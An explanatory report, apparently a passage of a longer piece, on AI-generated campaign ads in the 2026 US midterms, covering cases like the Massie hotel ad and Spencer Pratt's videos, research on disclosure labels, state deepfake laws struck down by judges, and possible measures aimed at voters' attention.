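Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his 19 May primary against Ed Gallrein, a challenger backed by Trump. Massie had often defied Trump and had helped lead the push in Congress to release the Epstein files. During the campaign, MAGA KY, a political group that can raise unlimited sums, paid for an ad that used AI to show Massie holding hands with the left-wing Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar and checking into a hotel with them. The ad disclosed the use of AI in a small notice, and its narrator called Massie's behavior a betrayal of the president and of Kentucky conservatives.

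Massie told The Washington Times that the ad's makers hoped older voters wouldn't realise it was a lie. Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, thought he had a point, because AI fakes can look smoother than real footage and repetition makes them more believable. Neither had measured how voters in the district responded to the ad.

Deception may not have been necessary, though. The joke works even for viewers who know the affair never happened, because its message is that Massie associates with the other party. If the ad moved votes, it probably did so by making Republicans think about loyalty to Trump, as we would expect from Tesler's work. But Trump's endorsement of Gallrein and ordinary attack ads carried the same message, and Massie's allies used AI too, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the hotel video cost him thousands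 of votes or none.

Massie's district includes counties in more than one television market, so the comparison of neighbouring counties might be possible here with records of where and how often the ad ran.

### Los Angeles

Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles against the Democratic incumbent, Karen Bass. A series of AI videos made him nationally famous as a candidate. One shows him as a Batman figure trying to save the city from Bass, who resembles the Joker. Fans made many of the videos and Pratt shared them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

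Here a challenger used spectacle against an officeholder, whereas the usual worry is that officeholders will use it to protect themselves. Pratt had lost his home in the Palisades fire of January 2025, and Bass's handling of the fire was central to his campaign. A cartoon of a ruined city and its villainous mayor may have exaggerated her failures, but it drew attention to her record. In New York's race for governor, the Republican challenger Bruce Blakeman similarly circulated ads that showed Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Mamdani gardening together while they plotted to raise the cost of living.

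A week after the June primary, FiftyPlusOne speculated, based on Pratt's experience, that such videos mostly excite online influencers who already like the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers without winning votes. Pratt's vote count doesn't show whether this is right, because he was already a celebrity and a well-known critic of the mayor before the videos spread.

### Did the ads backfire?

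Shuham reported a week before the vote that Republicans were using AI ads heavily while Democrats avoided them, betting that the ads would make Republicans look dishonest. Democrats won, but that doesn't show the ads had this effect. Democrats also didn't avoid AI entirely, as the Gottheimer boxing video shows.

Researchers disagreed before the election about what to expect. Kreps thought that Paxton risked being caught in a general backlash against AI. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, warned that bad feelings about a public figure can persist even when viewers know an ad is synthetic. O'Connor's view has more experimental support, since the deepfakes of von der Leyen and Pelosi damaged their targets despite viewers' doubts. Both could be right if an ad hurts both its target and its sponsor, in which case its effect on the margin could be close to zero.

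FiftyPlusOne describes an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that provides some evidence that AI ads lose persuasive power. The researchers added AI notices to a mix of real and fake videos. When the notices were easy to see, voters paid closer attention to the videos but trusted them less and were less receptive to their message. FiftyPlusOne suggests that an AI-generated Talarico singing about transgender children might therefore make voters doubt the claim about the real Talarico.

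That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment tested the effect of the notice, and only about a quarter of the AI ads that researchers found in 2026 carried one. The results may be a poor guide to how voters respond to an unlabelled ad, or to an obvious cartoon that its makers never expected anyone to believe.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited voters' anger about AI data centers with helping Democrats in key races. In Ohio, the CBS News exit poll found that people who opposed building data centers in their community favoured Brown. This backlash was against the industry and could have happened without any AI ads. Voters who resent a data center might also resent a candidate who campaigns with AI, a connection Talarico's advertising invited Texans to make. But opponents of data centers may have leaned Democratic anyway, and no survey appears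 to have asked voters whether a candidate's use of AI had changed their vote.

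## Do the rules on AI in elections address distraction?

Lawmakers have mostly worried that AI will fool voters. Laws against deception don't cover a video of a president in a crown, which may distract viewers without misleading them. Some US state laws also cover mockery, and judges have blocked several of those.

### What the rules cover

By late October 2026, 33 US states had passed a law on election deepfakes, according to the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The Massachusetts law expired in February 2025 and a judge has struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31. Gueorguieva and colleagues list one law for each of 26 states up to 2025. Of these states, Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain deceptive content, and the other 24 require a disclosure label. Penalties range from a civil fine of up to $1,000 in Utah to up to five years in prison in Mississippi.

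Most of these laws apply to "materially deceptive" content, which roughly means realistic media that would make a reasonable viewer believe someone said or did something they didn't. Ten of the 26 apply all year. The others apply only near an election, most often for the last 90 days. For the 2026 midterms that period began on 5 August, so Trump's surge of AI images in May came too early for it. (A late window makes some sense, because voters give the most weight to recent events.)

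Federal law does not require campaign ads to label AI content. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on AI in these ads, saying an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies regardless of technology. In October 2026 Shontel Brown, a Democratic congresswoman, proposed a national label for simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. The label could be the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol similar to the copyright sign.

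Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity to disclose that it is artificial. Companies that make image and video generators must also mark the output so that software can detect it, and an amendment gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market. Content counts as a deepfake under the Act only if it would falsely appear authentic. For evidently satirical or creative works, publishers need only mention the AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

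These rules mostly don't cover openly artificial satire, and when they do, a line of small print is usually enough to comply. Few viewers would mistake the jet video for real footage. The Kentucky ad that showed Thomas Massie going to a hotel with two Democrats already carried a notice. FiftyPlusOne notes that California required a label on Spencer Pratt's videos only if he meant them to harm a candidate or deceive voters. A few laws are broader. Wisconsin's covers AI content in communications meant to influence an election, so a campaign there might have to label an obvious cartoon, but the label wouldn't make the cartoon less distracting.

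### What the courts have objected to

| Law | Content it covers | When it applies | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Mainly digital fakes that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that are likely to harm a candidate | From 120 days before an election, in some cases until 60 days after | August 2025: barred the state from enforcing it against the people who sued |
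| Hawaii Act 191 | Election ads that would make a reasonable viewer believe the fake speech or conduct was real | From February of an election year to the general election | January 2026: struck it down |
| Montana SB 25 | AI ads that aim to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, or otherwise deceive voters | Last 60 days | September 2026: blocked enforcement against the people who sued while the case continues |

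In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez rejected California's argument that satire was safe from the law because it doesn't pretend to be an authentic record. Ordinary people had mistaken some of the satirists' videos for real ones, and the state itself had earlier argued that a voter could believe a parody that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. When Mendez asked whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position. The law allowed labelled satire, but Mendez concluded that the label "would kill the joke" because it had to be so large that it would often fill the screen.

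Mendez also objected that the law punished fakes that harm a candidate but not fakes that help one. This matters for accountability as well as free speech, because such a law restricts an opponent's mockery of the government but not the government's flattering videos of itself.

Hawaii's law had similar problems. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The law required a notice in letters at least as large as the biggest text in the picture, and a citation of the original source if she had altered an existing image. O'Brien said she would rather not post the images than comply. The Washington Times reported that Judge Shanlyn Park found the law discriminated by content and by speaker.

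The Montana case involved material closer to deception. A political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Three candidates complained under the state law, which requires a disclaimer on negative AI ads (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Judge Susan Watters sided with the committee, leaving it free to run its planned ads in the general election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

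These are trial court decisions, and higher courts could disagree. The California and Montana orders also protect only the people who sued, so other campaigns still have to follow those laws. But the judges' reasoning would apply even more strongly to a law against distraction. To enforce one, an official would have to decide which subjects voters should think about, and that official might well work for the government whose record voters were judging.

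Mendez prefers to remedy false political content with "counter speech", meaning that people answer it. That works better against deception than distraction, because a reply to a distracting video keeps people talking about the video. James Talarico's ad in a warehouse full of televisions is an example. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less explaining their plans.

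### What labels do to viewers

In 2024 Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University ran an online experiment on two of the state labels. Brennen described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two ads for invented candidates in county commission races, with Michigan's label, Florida's label or none. Michigan's label included the phrase "manipulated by technical means" to describe the video and didn't mention AI. Florida's read "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence".

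When an attack ad had no label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. A label lowered their rating of the attacker but didn't change their rating of the target. They marked down only candidates from their own party or with no clear party, probably because they already thought badly of the other side. Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers didn't notice the label. The label's wording also made a difference, and people who saw the Michigan label tended to assume the ad had been made with ordinary video editing.

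(Experts don't even agree on what these two laws cover. Brennen said that Michigan requires a label only on deceptive uses and Florida on all uses, while Gueorguieva and colleagues classify Florida's law as the one limited to deception.)

A small average effect can hide a larger one among the people who read the label. If one viewer in three notices the label and those viewers rate the sponsor 3 points lower, the average rating falls by only 1 point. A label that nobody could miss might triple that effect if the other viewers reacted the same way, but only testing a bigger label would show whether they would.

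A test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that prominent notices raised attention and lowered trust. Some of the videos were real, so at least part of the distrust may have come from the notices rather than anything odd in the footage. FiftyPlusOne's account of the test gives no figures for either effect, so it's hard to say how much trust a campaign would lose.

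Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) measured the effect of "AI-generated" labels on news headlines. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The drop was about a third as large as the one caused by a "false" label. Labels on true content could therefore harm accountability by making an accurate ad about a hospital closure less credible because the campaign used AI to illustrate it.

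The result on attention matters most for distraction. If a visible notice makes people watch more closely, it could slightly increase the time a clip takes from other subjects, although nobody has measured what those viewers would otherwise have watched. Labels could still reduce spectacle indirectly by making it less useful to the sponsor. Matthew Dempsey (2026) found that voters who saw an AI disclosure thought the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. But this gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off, and nearly three-quarters of the AI ads researchers found in 2026 had none. This effect on trust and authenticity also probably depends on viewers learning something new from the label, and the jet video's viewers already knew it was AI.

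Before Vermont enacted its law in March 2026, Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures told the state's legislature that the research "isn't clear that disclosure labels work" (Kuckuk 2025). Gueorguieva and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier state laws had reduced candidates' use of AI.

### Measures aimed at attention

Newsrooms have the most direct influence over how widely a president's post spreads, because Truth Social's audience is small. An editor can describe a post in one sentence without replaying the clip, or mention it only in a story about the policy it concerns. Some evidence suggests that such choices matter. Chris Wells and colleagues (2016) found that when people retweeted Trump more during the 2016 Republican primaries, more news coverage followed. King and colleagues showed that even a few small outlets can shift what Americans discuss for several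 days.

But a president's posts also show voters how he behaves in office, so editors who ignored them would hide something voters may reasonably judge him on. Editors would also look partisan if they held back only on one party's posts. Some posts need an answer, such as the one about Hakeem Jeffries that made a false claim about healthcare. Newsrooms could meet much of this objection with a consistent rule for both parties, under which they fully report any post that announces a policy, makes a factual claim or targets a private person, and give every other post a sentence. No study appears to have tested whether that would give policy more time. Editors might fill the time with celebrity news, as Fox did with Sydney Sweeney's jeans advertisement.

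Platforms could rank spectacle lower in feeds. During the 2020 US election, Meta let Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switch some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in their experiment to a feed in date order for three months. Those users spent less time on the apps and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and knowledge didn't detectably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension, without X's help, to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. People who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. A similar tool could move AI clips of politicians down a feed and record whether people then read more about prices or hospitals.

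Governments can't easily require such ranking, and there is good reason not to let them, since they could use the power to bury their critics' jokes. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its main feed as protected expression. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users flagged. Judge Mendez struck it down because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what users post. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state has asked an appeals court to reinstate it. Letting users choose their own ranking avoids the constitutional problem, but the people most easily distracted probably wouldn't install a filter.

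Access to data on reach would help researchers measure distraction, though it wouldn't reduce it. Since October 2025, researchers approved by European regulators have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to elections, among other things. The United States has no equivalent. Such data could expose what individuals read, and American courts are wary of forced disclosure even when the aim is transparency. Mendez's order cites an appeals court that applied the strictest constitutional test to a California law requiring reports from social media companies. A narrower rule requiring platforms to publish only how many different people in each state saw a politician's post would raise few privacy concerns, though it might still face that test.

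Limits on government accounts face the weakest free-speech objection because they restrict the government's own speech. Congress already bars agencies from spending money on propaganda it hasn't authorised. In 2015 its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule with a social media campaign that hid the agency's role. Canada has required federal advertising to be non-partisan since 2016, and an outside body reviews the larger campaigns. Such limits are workable, but nobody seems to have studied whether they change what voters pay attention to.

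Enforcement would be difficult because officials who work for a president are unlikely to police the president's jokes. A later president could also use a vague ban on "spectacle" to silence agencies that use humour for good reasons, such as getting people vaccinated. A narrower rule could forbid spending public money on AI media that depicts political opponents, and an auditor who answers to the legislature could check compliance. This rule might have stopped the White House account from reposting the jet video with laughing emojis, but it would not have stopped Trump from posting the video on his own account, where most of his AI content appears.
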